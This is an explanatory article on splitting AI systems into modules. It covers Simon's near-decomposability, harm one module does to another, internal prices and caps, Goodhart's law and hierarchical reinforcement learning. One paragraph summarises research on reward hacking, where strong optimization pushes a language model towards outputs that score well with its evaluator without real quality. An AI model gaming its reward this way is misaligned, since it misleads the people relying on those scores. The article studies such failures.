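# Splitting an AI task into parts: near-decomposability and the harm one module can do to another

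## Nearly decomposable systems and independent objectives

Task decomposition divides a large job into smaller ones that separate parts of a system can carry out. Engineers build most large AI systems this way because a small part is easier to train, test and replace than the whole. Each part usually gets its own measure of success, such as an error rate or a running time. This saves a great deal of work, but it relies on the assumption that improving a part by its own measure does not make the whole worse. Whether that is true depends on how the parts affect one another. The usual starting point for studying these effects is the "nearly decomposable system", an idea of Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and a founder of AI research.

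A warehouse might use one program to choose a shelf for each arriving box and another to plan the routes robots take to fetch boxes for customers. The operator wants to keep the total time per box low, but scores the shelving program by the seconds it takes to put a box away and the fetching program by the seconds it takes to bring one out. If the shelving program learns to use the nearest free slot every time, it saves ten seconds per box. But this scatters popular goods around the building, which adds twenty-five seconds to each fetch. The shelving program's score improves even though each box takes fifteen seconds longer overall.

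Each program is a *module*, a part of a system that handles one subtask and that engineers can change or train separately. The shelving program is *upstream* and the fetching program is *downstream*, because the fetching program takes the state of the shelves as its input. A *local objective* is the measure that engineers use to train, reward or judge one module, and the *global objective* measures how well the whole system does its task. *Coupling* is any effect of one module's actions on what another module faces or achieves. It can be harmless or even useful. If the shelving program had put the best-selling goods near the door, the same coupling would have shortened the routes. The twenty-five lost seconds are a *cross-module externality*, an effect of one module on another's results that the first module's local objective does not include.

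### Watches, a safe and a building

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Simon asked why so many complex systems, from living cells to companies, consist of parts that themselves consist of smaller parts. In his parable, two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep telephoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer a call, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of those to make the watch, so when he answers a call he loses only his work on the assembly he was putting together.

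Simon put numbers on the difference. Let the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one part be 0.01. Tempus then gets through a whole watch without interruption about 44 times in a million attempts (0.99 to the power 1,000), and Hora gets through a subassembly nine times in ten. An interruption costs Tempus the work on about 100 parts and Hora the work on about five. On the other side of the account, Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for every watch. Multiplying these ratios gives

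$$\frac{1}{111}\times\frac{100}{5}\times\frac{0.99^{10}}{0.99^{1000}}\approx 4{,}000,$$

so Tempus needs about four thousand times as long. The estimate flatters Hora a little, because it charges him five parts for every attempt although a finished subassembly takes ten. Counting every step gives about 2.3 million steps for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio nearer two thousand. The argument does not need the exact figure, and Simon told his readers not to take it seriously when he carried the parable over to biological evolution.

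The watchmakers show why stable parts help someone who has to build under interruption, but not how to judge a part, since both men already know how a watch fits together. Simon's example of a safe comes closer to showing this. The lock has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly can expect to need half of 100<sup>10</sup> attempts, or fifty billion billion. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever any one dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar needs about fifty tries per dial, or five hundred in all. Each click works as a perfect local objective because the burglar can set one dial and leave it alone, whatever the other nine are set to.

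Most modules influence one another, unlike the dials. Simon illustrated this kind of interaction with a building whose outer walls insulate perfectly. The walls between its rooms insulate well, but the thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles insulate badly. At first, temperatures vary widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, though large differences may remain between rooms. After several days, the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

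Simon wrote the strengths of these interactions into a table with one row and one column per cubicle. Each entry is the rate at which heat flows between two cubicles per degree of temperature difference. The entry is zero for cubicles without a common wall, large for cubicles in the same room, and small for cubicles on either side of a room wall. In his example of eight cubicles in three rooms, grouping the cubicles by room puts all the large numbers in three square blocks along the diagonal. Every entry outside the blocks is zero or smaller than a bound he called epsilon. A *nearly decomposable system* is one with a table of this kind, where interactions are strong within the system's parts and weak, but not negligible, between them.

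Simon drew two propositions from the picture. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others' short-run behaviour. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only in an aggregate way. Once temperatures have evened out among the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building, because only a room's average temperature affects its neighbours. Simon thought that departments in a company work much like the rooms, since most people deal mainly with a few colleagues close to them.

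### The theorem behind the building

The proof was a year older than the essay. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, showed that one can treat a nearly decomposable system as two simpler systems laid on top of each other: a set of independent subsystems, which governs the short run, and an aggregate system with one variable per subsystem, which governs the long run. Yu, Delvenne and colleagues (2020), in *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks*, give a compact modern statement. For a building with two rooms, let the row of numbers $x(t)$ list the share of the building's heat in each cubicle at time $t$, with $x_1$ for the cubicles of one room and $x_2$ for those of the other. Every time step multiplies this row by a matrix:

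$$x(t+1)=x(t)\,P,\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}P_{11}&P_{12}\\P_{21}&P_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

The blocks $P_{11}$ and $P_{22}$ describe how heat moves inside each room, and $P_{12}$ and $P_{21}$ how it passes through the wall between them. If the off-diagonal blocks were zero, the rooms would be two separate systems. The theorem says what happens when they are merely small. Fix any margin of error. Then, provided $P$ is close enough to a matrix with zeros off the diagonal, there is a time $T$ before which one can ignore the wall and compute each room by itself:

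$$x(t)\approx\bigl(x_1(0)P_{11}^{\,t},\;x_2(0)P_{22}^{\,t}\bigr).$$

The total heat in each room always changes according to a two-by-two matrix, with one row and one column for each room. After $T$, the heat inside a room also keeps a fixed pattern, so the room's total is enough to reconstruct the reading in every cubicle.

According to *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, the proof covers systems in which each subsystem has one significant characteristic root. In the building, this means that each room has one lasting pattern, the even temperature, and all other patterns fade quickly. A room divided by a thick wall would have two lasting patterns and need two thermometers. The coupling between subsystems must also be weak enough. Yu and colleagues point out that the permitted strength can depend on every entry of the diagonal blocks, so applying the theorem requires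 full knowledge of the system. An engineer who has measured only a single weak link between two modules therefore cannot yet tell whether the theorem applies.

### Four cubicles in numbers

A hypothetical building illustrates the two speeds. Room A has cubicles A1 and A2, room B has cubicles B1 and B2, and heat passes between the rooms only through the wall between A2 and B1. The table gives the rates per hour.

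| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

A rate of 1 means that a cubicle gains one degree per hour for every degree by which its neighbour is warmer. Inside a room, the warm cubicle cools as fast as the cold one warms, so the gap between them closes at a rate of 2 per hour. Its time constant, the time it takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size, is half an hour. Little heat crosses the wall between the rooms, and it spreads over the two cubicles on each side, so each room's average moves by only 0.005 degrees an hour per degree of difference. The gap between the averages therefore closes at 0.01 per hour, with a time constant of about 100 hours.

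Suppose A1 and A2 start at 30 and 20 degrees, and B1 and B2 at 15 and 5, so the room averages are 25 and 10. After two hours, the cubicles in each room agree to within about a quarter of a degree, while the averages have moved by roughly an eighth of a degree. A forecast that ignored heat flow between the rooms would still be very accurate. After 100 hours, the averages are about 20.3 and 14.7, and the same forecast of 25 and 10 is wrong by nearly five degrees in each room. A model with only one temperature per room does far better, giving a gap between the rooms of 5.5 degrees, compared with 5.6 in the full calculation.

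### Weak coupling does not make an objective separable

Nothing in this building has a goal. Simon's propositions describe how fast influences travel between subsystems and how much detail they carry. Giving each module an objective of its own requires something different, a *separable objective*, which is a global objective that is a sum of terms, each depending on one module's choices only:

$$G(x_1,\dots,x_n)=g_1(x_1)+\dots+g_n(x_n).$$

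$x_i$ stands for the choices of module $i$. When $G$ has this form, engineers can tune each module on its own term, because maximizing each term maximizes the sum. For the clicking safe, the number of dials in the right position is such an objective. A smooth objective for two modules has this form if the mixed derivative $\partial^2G/\partial x_1\partial x_2$ is zero everywhere, which means that the gain from a small change in one module does not depend on the other module's choices.

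A system can be nearly decomposable and fail this test. Suppose each room of the small building has a thermostat, and the owner keeps pairs of instruments, one of each pair in each room, that work best when both rooms have the same temperature. The global objective is then $G=-(T_A-T_B)^2$, where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the temperatures of the rooms. If thermostat A's local objective is to hold 21 degrees and thermostat B's is to hold 18, both can succeed completely and the owner still scores −9. The best temperature for room A is whatever temperature room B has. Thicker insulation would not help, because the dependence comes from what the owner wants, not from heat passing through the wall. An objective can also be separable when the system is not nearly decomposable. If the owner cares only about the total heat in the building, each heater adds its own output to the sum, so the objective is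 separable even if the rooms have no walls between them.

In *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, Watson and Pollack draw a similar distinction in evolutionary theory. They model a network of four genes, each on (1) or off (0), grouped in two pairs with stronger links within pairs than between them. The network is modular by the usual structural criterion, but the most stable state of one pair is 00 when the other pair is at 00, and 11 when the other pair is at 11. Two of a pair's four possible states are therefore never the most stable, and which of the remaining two is most stable depends entirely on the other pair. Watson and Pollack call a module "separable" only if the same state is most stable whatever the rest of the system does. If more than one state can be most stable, but not all of them, they call this modular interdependency.

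Watson and Pollack's amended version of Simon's safe shows how splitting a problem still helps in that middle case. Each of the ten dials clicks at two settings, only one of which is correct. Testing every setting of every dial takes the burglar 1,000 attempts and leaves 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations to try. These local tests eliminate nearly all the combinations, but testing single dials cannot narrow the choice any further. Watson and Pollack also built a scoring rule on the pattern of the two gene pairs. Under this rule, 0000 and 1111 score 12 points and 0011 scores 8, while any single change to 0011 lowers its score to 6. A search that improves one element at a time therefore stops at 0011, because the two genes in each half already match.

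A separate difficulty is that harm can build up over time, even when the global objective is just the sum of what happens in each room. Suppose room B is a cold store, and the thermostat in room A, judged only on A's comfort, keeps A 20 degrees above B's starting temperature. With the leak of the small building, and no cooling in B, the store warms by 0.1 degrees in the first hour, by 2.3 degrees in a day and by more than 11 in a week. An engineer who tests the thermostat for an hour, with thermometers that show half degrees, will find no effect on B, because Simon's short-run independence holds for this building. The loss grows with the strength of the coupling, but even weak coupling causes damage if the module runs for long enough.

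A trial therefore has to last about as long as the slow exchange between modules takes, which may be hundreds of times longer than a module needs to settle by itself. Simon's proposition about the long run reduces how much the engineer has to measure during the trial. The average temperature of the room next door accounts for nearly all of its effect, so the engineer need not track each cubicle in it.

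### How far the idea reaches

Simon hoped that his theories would have some relevance to other complex systems, but added that "application would be too strong a term". He noted that near-decomposability is a strong property and that vanishingly few conceivable systems have it; how few depends on how small epsilon must be. He did believe that nature favours such systems. He and Ando had economics in mind in 1961, but there is an exception even there: most industries trade heavily with only a few others, while household consumption has strong links to almost all of them. In an AI system, a memory or computing budget that every module draws on would be the same kind of exception. Simon also left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic to them because they do not notice the parts that are not.

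The blog essay *Complex systems* points out that Simon's expectation rests on design or natural selection. Many of the processes that shape a city involve neither, so cities may well be less decomposable than his examples. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, the philosopher Paul Cilliers found it a little optimistic to suppose that connections cutting across the hierarchy matter less than those within it. He argued that such connections are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. The 1961 theorem does not answer this objection because it applies to linear systems, in which doubling a disturbance doubles its effect. In a nonlinear system, a weak link can push a module past a threshold, and the response may then be disproportionately large.

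In *A contraction based, singular perturbation approach to near-decomposability in complex systems*, Bousquet and Slotine (2015) work out, for one class of systems, how weak the links between modules must be. They assume that the effect of each module's starting conditions would fade exponentially fast if the module were isolated. They then derive a critical coupling strength, below which the whole system is certain to behave approximately as the sum of its parts. Their example is a building with two floors of two rooms each, nonlinear heat flow, and a small air-conditioning system between two rooms on different floors. The air conditioning is meant to bring the two rooms to the same temperature, but its thermostats are reversed, so it drives their temperatures apart.

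The critical value is about 0.2, on a scale where 1 would make the links between floors as strong as those within a floor. In simulations at half the critical value, each floor evens out quickly and the difference between floors then fades slowly, as Simon's account predicts. At two and a half times the critical value, the building has several resting states, so its final temperatures depend on its starting temperatures. At five times the critical value, it is often unstable. Testing either floor in isolation would reveal nothing wrong at any of these settings, because each floor by itself still settles to an even temperature.

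## Two modules that interfere: a worked model with prices

A small model shows how much a system loses when each of its modules follows its own objective and ignores the other. The model is constructed, and its numbers describe no real system. Two modules share a server. The first does an amount of work $a$ and the second an amount $b$, neither of which can be negative, and the global objective is

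$$G(a,b)=10a-a^2+10b-b^2-c\,ab.$$

The first module's local objective is $10a-a^2$. Each extra unit of work adds less than the one before, and work beyond 5 units makes the module's own result worse. The second module has the same objective in $b$. The last term is the cross-module externality, which might be the time both modules lose when they compete for the processor. The parameter $c$ sets the strength of the coupling.

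A module that ignores the other chooses 5, because the gain from a little more work, $10-2a$, is zero there. Two such modules together score $50-25c$. An engineer who tuned them jointly would also count the harm and solve $10-2a-cb=0$ together with the matching equation for $b$. For $c$ up to 2, this gives each module $10/(2+c)$ units of work and the system a score of $100/(2+c)$. The loss from independence is therefore

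$$\frac{100}{2+c}-(50-25c)=\frac{25c^2}{2+c}.$$

| Coupling $c$ | Score with independent modules | Best joint score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5 | 47.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 25 | 33.3 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

When $c$ is small, the avoidable loss, which is the amount joint tuning would recover, grows roughly with $c^2$, so it is very small under weak coupling. At $c=0.1$ the harm takes 2.5 points from the independent modules, but joint tuning would recover only 0.12 of them, because the best joint setting has both modules working almost as hard as before and leaves most of the harm in place. An engineer deciding whether to tune two modules jointly should therefore estimate the avoidable loss, which can be far smaller than the total harm. At $c=1$ the avoidable loss is a quarter of what the system could achieve.

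### Charging a module for the harm it does

The engineer can often remove this loss while still optimizing each module separately, by using an *internal price*, a charge subtracted from a module's local objective for the harm its choice does to the others. At $c=1$, one more unit of $a$ adds $b$ to the harm, and at the joint optimum $b$ is 10/3. With a charge of 10/3 per unit, the first module maximizes $10a-a^2-\tfrac{10}{3}a$ and sets $a$ to 10/3. The second module faces the same charge and makes the same choice, so the system reaches its best score of 33.3. Neither module needs information about the other, but whoever sets the charge has to know how much harm an extra unit does.

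Economists have long proposed taxes of this kind for pollution, and congestion charges on roads follow the same logic. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, objected that such taxes had rarely proved feasible, because nobody could measure the damage done by one more unit of pollution. In the two-module model, a rough estimate helps a good deal. If the engineer sets the charge while both modules are working at 5, it comes to 5 per unit. Both modules then cut back to 2.5 and the score rises from 25 to 31.25, which recovers three quarters of the loss. Recalculating the charge after each round of choices gives 2.5, then 3.75, then 3.125, and it settles at 10/3.

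### Finding the price by trial

The general method for finding such prices is *dual decomposition*, which Boyd, Xiao and colleagues (2008) set out step by step in *Notes on Decomposition Methods*. It is easiest to follow when the modules share a fixed resource. For example, the two modules could keep their local objectives, without the harm term, and share a server that has only 20/3 units of memory, with each unit of work needing one unit. Each module requests 5 units, 10 in total. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "competitive resource overreach", where each agent's demand is reasonable by its own measure but the total exceeds the capacity, even though a workable allocation exists. The paper studies the problem with five service agents, for images, text, video, code and voice, that request computing power from one server.

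The method replaces the memory limit with a charge $\lambda$ per unit, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

$$L=\bigl[10a-a^2-\lambda a\bigr]+\bigl[10b-b^2-\lambda b\bigr]+\tfrac{20}{3}\lambda.$$

For any given $\lambda$ this is a separable objective, with one bracket for each module. A coordinator, which can be a very simple program, then searches for the right charge:

1. The coordinator announces $\lambda$, starting from zero.
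2. Each module picks the amount of work that maximizes its own bracket.
3. The coordinator adds up the requests. It raises $\lambda$ if they exceed the memory and lowers it if they fall short, in proportion to the difference, but never below zero.
4. The two sides repeat this until the requests fit.

If the coordinator changes the charge $\lambda$ by half the difference each time, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1.67, 2.5 and 2.92, while the total request falls from 10 to 8.33, 7.5 and 7.08. The charge approaches 10/3 and the request approaches 20/3. If the coordinator changes the charge by more than twice the difference, each correction increases the error.

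In the early rounds the modules request more memory than exists, so the coordinator has to finish the search before the work starts, or scale the requests back. These rounds are still useful because $L$, calculated with the modules' best replies, is never lower than the best achievable score, whatever the charge. The coordinator can therefore see how much a further search could still gain. Here $L$ is 50 in the first round and 45.8 in the second, and the true optimum is 44.4. Boyd and colleagues extend the method to a quantity that appears in both modules' objectives. Each module gets its own copy of the quantity, a constraint requires the copies to agree, and the multiplier becomes the price of disagreement. In his lecture slides, Boyd applies the same idea to a data network, where every link has a price per unit of traffic and each data flow sets its rate using only the sum of the prices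 along its route.

The idea goes back to Dantzig and Wolfe's *Decomposition Principle for Linear Programs* (1960). A linear program is an optimization problem in which the objective and all the limits are straight-line functions of the choices. In their procedure, the coordinator sends prices to the manager of each part, and each manager replies with the best plan at those prices. The coordinator then finds the best mix of all the plans received so far, uses it to work out new prices, and sends those out. The process ends after a finite number of rounds. Dantzig and Wolfe thought it gave some rationale for decentralized decisions within companies.

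The coordinator has to do the mixing because prices alone may not produce the right answer in a linear problem. Suppose a module gains exactly 10 for every unit up to its capacity of 5. It requests 5 units at any charge below 10 and none at any charge above 10. At exactly 10, every amount up to 5 gives it the same net gain. If the best plan for the whole system gives this module 2 units, no charge will make it request 2. According to *Decomposition, Pricing for Decentralization and External Economies*, which examines such procedures for companies with several divisions, internal prices can deal with externalities, but in many cases no prices will lead divisions acting independently to choose what is best for the company.

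The two-module model avoids this problem because its gains are quadratic, so each module has exactly one best reply to every charge. Davenport and Romberg state in their course notes that, when minimizing costs, the right multipliers recover the joint optimum if the Lagrangian ($L$ above) has only one minimizer. Strictly convex costs guarantee this. When modules maximize gains instead, the equivalent condition is that gains are strictly concave, meaning that each further unit is worth less than the last.

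### A correct charge for the wrong plan

If we raise $c$ in the harm term to 3, the equations for the joint optimum give $a=b=2$, and a charge of 6 per unit leads both modules to those levels. The charge equals the harm an extra unit does, and each module makes its best reply to it. The system then scores 20, but it would score 25 if the engineer switched the second module off and let the first work alone at 5 units.

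At $c=3$, the point $(2,2)$ solves the equations but is not a maximum. It is the best plan in which both modules work equally hard, but shifting some work from either module to the other improves the score. For $c$ below 2, $G$ has the shape of a single hill, so the average of two plans always scores at least as well as the two plans do on average. At $c=3$ this fails, which makes the problem *non-convex*. The plans $(5,0)$ and $(0,5)$ each score 25, but the plan halfway between them, $(2.5,2.5)$, scores 18.75.

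Different charges for the two modules can support the better plan. A charge of 0 on the first and 15 on the second leads to $(5,0)$, and each charge again equals the harm of an extra unit. Several plans can therefore each have correct charges, and the charges do not show which plan is best. Suppose the second module's gain is $12b-b^2$, so that running it alone is worth 36. If the first module is already working at 5, the second stays off because it faces a charge of 15 for a unit that adds at most 12 to its gain. The first module's charge is 0 because the second is off and there is no output to harm. The system stays at 25 when it could reach 36. To find the better plan, the engineer has to compare whole plans, which splitting the task was supposed to avoid.

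Adjusting the charge round by round also fails. With the original gains and both modules at 5, the charge at $c=3$ is 15, so both modules stop. The charge then falls to zero and both return to 5, where the system scores −25.

Even in a convex problem, a charge covers only the harm that somebody has noticed. Suppose at $c=1$ that the first module also delays a nightly backup, which lowers the true score by 4 per unit of $a$, and that nobody has recorded this. With the charge of 10/3 on both modules, the true score is 20 instead of 33.3. The best possible score is 25.3, which would require a charge of 8.67 on the first module, leaving it almost idle at 0.67 units. Charging for one resource can also make things worse elsewhere, for instance if a module saves memory by filling a disk that nobody charges for. Because damage is hard to measure, Baumol and Oates proposed starting from fixed standards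 of environmental quality instead, which they admitted would be somewhat arbitrary.

### A charge or a limit

An engineer can also cap a module's work directly. In the model at $c=1$, a cap of 10/3 on each module has the same effect as a charge of 10/3. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) showed that caps and charges are equivalent when the coordinator knows everything and worked out which is better when it does not.

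A single module doing $a$ units of work harms the rest of the system by $\tfrac{k}{2}a^2$. Its own gain, before any charge, is either $12a-a^2$ or $8a-a^2$, with equal probability. The module knows which before it chooses $a$, but the coordinator must set its rule without knowing. If $k=1$, the best charge is 10/3 per unit, and the gain minus the harm averages 17.2. The best cap, treated as an assigned amount as in Weitzman, is 10/3 units and yields an average of 16.7. The charge does better because it lets the module work more when its work is worth more. If $k=6$, the best charge is 7.5, and the module does either 0.25 or 2.25 units of work. Harm now rises so steeply that this variation does more damage than the flexibility is worth, and the charge yields an average of 4.25, against 6.25 for an assigned amount of 1.25 units.

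Weitzman's general formula for the advantage of a price over a quantity is

$$\Delta=\frac{\sigma^2}{2C''^2}\,(B''+C'').$$

In the example, $\sigma^2 = 4$ is the variance of the module's marginal gain, $C'' = 2$ is how fast the marginal gain falls with each extra unit, and $B'' = -k$ is minus the rate at which the marginal harm rises. The charge is better when $k$ is below 2, and the limit is better when $k$ is above 2. If uncertainty about the size of the harm is unrelated to uncertainty about the gain, it affects both instruments equally and so does not appear in the formula. The formula relies on quadratic approximations of the curves near the optimum. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) later extended the framework to several regulators who affect one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each should still choose by the original rule.

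Weitzman expected limits to work better where parts of an organization must coordinate closely. If a factory makes too few of a specialized ball bearing, all the machines and materials waiting for it stand idle, and the loss far exceeds the value of the missing bearings. Similarly, a program that goes slightly over its memory limit on a shared server can crash everything else. A charge suits processor time better, because a busy processor usually slows work down gradually. A common charge also becomes more attractive as the number of independent modules grows, since it shifts work towards those that currently gain most from it. However, Weitzman noted that companies almost never run themselves on internal prices. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a small scale about a decade earlier and gone back to ordinary planning. The kitchen example in a forum debate about AI subgoals involves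 the same choice.

### The same coupling under stronger optimization

So far the modules' capability has been fixed. Now let the first module's gain be $10sa-a^2$ and the second's $10sb-b^2$, where a higher $s$ means a module can get more value from its work, and let the harm be $0.001\,a^2b^2$. A module that ignores the other works at $5s$.

| Capability $s$ | Gains of both modules | Harm | Global score |
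|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.6 | 49.4 |
| 4 | 800 | 160 | 640 |
| 6 | 1,800 | 810 | 990 |
| 8 | 3,200 | 2,560 | 640 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 6,250 | −1,250 |

The harm coefficient stays at 0.001, but the gains grow with the square of $s$ and the harm with its fourth power, so harm that is negligible at first eventually exceeds the modules' combined gains. As $s$ increases, the global score rises until $s$ reaches about 6.3, then falls even though both local scores keep rising. At $s=10$, joint tuning would hold each module to about 28 units instead of 50 and give a global score of about 3,400. The charge needed for this is 44 per unit, compared with 0.23 at $s=1$. A charge set correctly for the weak modules would therefore do almost nothing to limit the harm from the strong ones.

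Economists and AI researchers know this pattern as *Goodhart's law*, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in 1975, that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. He was talking about British monetary policy, as the blog essay *goodhart as epistemologist* explains. One measure of the money supply had moved fairly steadily with prices and economic activity until the authorities made it a target to steer them.

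The table fits model insufficiency, one of the variants that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In this variant, someone learns a simple relationship from ordinary conditions, where the higher-order terms are too small to matter, and optimization then moves the system to where they do. An engineer who tested the modules at $s=1$ would see harm of about 1 per cent and could reasonably treat the local scores as a measure of the whole. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar course in the training of language models. Early on, a high score from the automated evaluator goes with real quality. Later it stops doing so, which the paper attributes to strong optimization pushing the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

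Testing upgrades separately can miss the harm they do together. If only the first module improves to $s=10$, it works at 50 while the second stays at 5. The harm is then 62.5, and the global score rises from 49.4 to about 2,460. Upgrading the second module as well raises its own gain from 25 to 2,500, the same increase as the first module's, but the harm rises to 6,250 and the global score drops to −1,250. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) makes the broader point that several agents can accidentally cause over-optimization failures in more complex ways than one agent can.

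Stronger optimization is not always harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the measure as the true goal plus an error and compares how common extreme values of each are. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error, selecting for a higher measure still helps. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful. In the two-module model, further optimization eventually becomes harmful because the omitted harm outgrows the gains.

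Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a more general result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment and pursues a fixed objective over outcomes, and this objective carries limited information about what the designer wants. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent does worse than one that acts at random. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that for any amount of information, however small, some objective beats the random agent when optimized to some moderate level. The main theorem assumes that the designer's valuations of different outcomes are independent, so learning how the designer values one outcome gives no information about another. A second version relaxes this but still assumes independence between groups of similar outcomes. The global score in the table also peaks at a middle level of capability,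 but for a simpler reason. The local objectives leave out one known term, and adding it would fix them.

There is less evidence from actual AI agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) let seven agents running small language models compete over 500 rounds for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. An agent scored a point for using the resource when there was room or staying away when there was not, and lost a point otherwise. The simplest population overloaded the resource least when it could serve fewer than about half the agents. When it could serve more, the populations with varied models that learned from their results brought overload close to zero. In the population whose agents also formed groups, when there was room for only one agent, the resource was overloaded in about 92 per cent of rounds, while the agents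 inclined to trust their own model's forecast won 84 per cent of the time.

These results are consistent with the model, in which local scores can be high while the system does badly, but they do not isolate the effect of optimization strength. The simplest agents tossed a coin whose odds Johnson had set so that average demand exactly matched capacity. Part of their advantage under scarcity may therefore come from this built-in information about the resource, which no other population had in that form.

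## A robot choosing a door: subtasks that follow one another

The two modules in the worked model harm each other while both are running. A module can also harm one that starts after it has finished, because the later module must start from the situation the earlier one left. Researchers have studied this problem in *reinforcement learning*, where a program, usually called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that may be negative. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *value* of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows a given policy.

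Long tasks are slow to learn because information about a reward at the end has to spread back through every earlier step. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the task into subtasks, each with its own policy, and a parent task selects which subtask to run next.

### A taxi and its subtasks

One well-known method of this kind is MAXQ, which Dietterich (2000) presented in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. His main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to collect a passenger at one of four marked places and drop them off at another. The taxi loses 1 point for every action, earns 20 for a delivery, and loses a further 10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. The programmer defines one subtask for getting the passenger and one for delivering them, and both use a third that drives the taxi to a given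 place. The programmer also specifies the states in which each subtask ends and, if some endings are better than others, an extra reward for each ending.

MAXQ splits the value of running subtask $a$ within task $i$, starting from state $s$, into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a)=V(a,s)+C(i,s,a).$$

$V(a,s)$ is the reward the agent collects while $a$ runs. $C(i,s,a)$, the completion value, is the reward it collects between the end of $a$ and the end of $i$. Suppose the passenger is one square away and wants to go seven squares from there. Getting the passenger takes one move and one pickup, at −1 each, so $V$ is −2. Delivering them takes eight actions and earns 20 points, so $C$ is 12, and the whole trip is worth 10. $V + C$ includes rewards only until task $i$ ends, so a subtask's own values leave out everything that happens afterward.

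This makes the subtasks easy to learn, because the driving subtask can ignore where the passenger is and where they want to go. For the taxi problem, MAXQ has to store 14,000 values without such omissions and 632 with them, while a learner that uses no subtasks stores 3,000. In a version of the task with unreliable steering, MAXQ with omissions reached the best result its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and the learner without subtasks needed roughly twice as many to match it. MAXQ without omissions was slower than the learner without subtasks, so the gain in speed in this experiment depended on how much each subtask could ignore.

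### The nearest door

Dietterich used a small maze to show the harm this can do. A robot starts in the left of two rooms, which are connected by two doors, and has to reach a goal in the right one. It loses 1 point for every move. One subtask is to leave the left room, and the other is to reach the goal from wherever the robot enters the right room. The distances below are invented for illustration.

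| | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Far door | 5 | 4 | 9 |

If both doors count equally as ways of leaving the room, the best policy for the first subtask is to take the near door. In the second subtask, the robot follows the shortest path from that door to the goal, but the whole trip takes 12 steps instead of 9.

Dietterich calls a policy *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks it uses. The 12-step trip meets this definition. A *hierarchically optimal* policy earns the most reward of any policy the hierarchy allows (here, the 9-step trip). Even so, it can earn less than the best policy without a hierarchy. For example, in the taxi task with unreliable steering, the passenger also changed destination with probability 0.3 soon after getting in.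 A policy that had to finish driving to the old destination before choosing a new one lost time.

The two rooms are coupled through the *exit state*, the state of the world when one subtask ends and the next begins. Using the near door saves the upstream subtask two steps but adds five to the downstream one, a cross-module externality. More training of either subtask would not help, because the robot already leaves the first room as fast as possible and takes the shortest path from each door to the goal.

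According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because their subtasks could end in only one state. Getting the passenger is close to this kind of subtask, since it always ends with the passenger in the taxi at the place where they were waiting. The taxi's route there doesn't affect the delivery, so the programmer can judge this subtask on its own. To check for this kind of coupling, an engineer can list the states in which a subtask may end and ask whether the rest of the task is harder from some than from others.

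### Rewards at the exits

The programmer can fix the door problem by giving each exit a reward equal to the value of what follows. With −9 at the near door and −4 at the far one, the near door is worth −12 to the first subtask and the far door −9, so the robot takes the far door. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so a penalty of 5 on the near door and none on the far one would lead to the same choice. This penalty also works from other squares in the room, because the robot then takes the far door exactly when that door is less than five steps further away.

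This is an internal price like those in the worked model, and it needs the same kind of information from outside the module. To set it exactly, the programmer has to know how much reward the best policy would earn from every exit, which is part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, uses the solution to correct the guesses, and repeats. In the two-room example, one correction is enough. With both doors initially valued at zero, the robot takes the near one. Solving the second room shows that the near door is worth −9 and the far door −4, so in the next round the robot takes the far one. But each round solves the whole hierarchy again, which can take as long as solving the original task without subtasks. Researchers have since tried to learn local rewards for the components of language-model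 pipelines.

In his own experiments, Dietterich used a simpler rule. A subtask received no extra reward if it ended in one of its goal states, and a fixed penalty, such as 100 points, if it ended anywhere else. He reports that this worked very well on his test problems. The rule keeps a subtask from ending in failure, but it gives two acceptable doors the same score.

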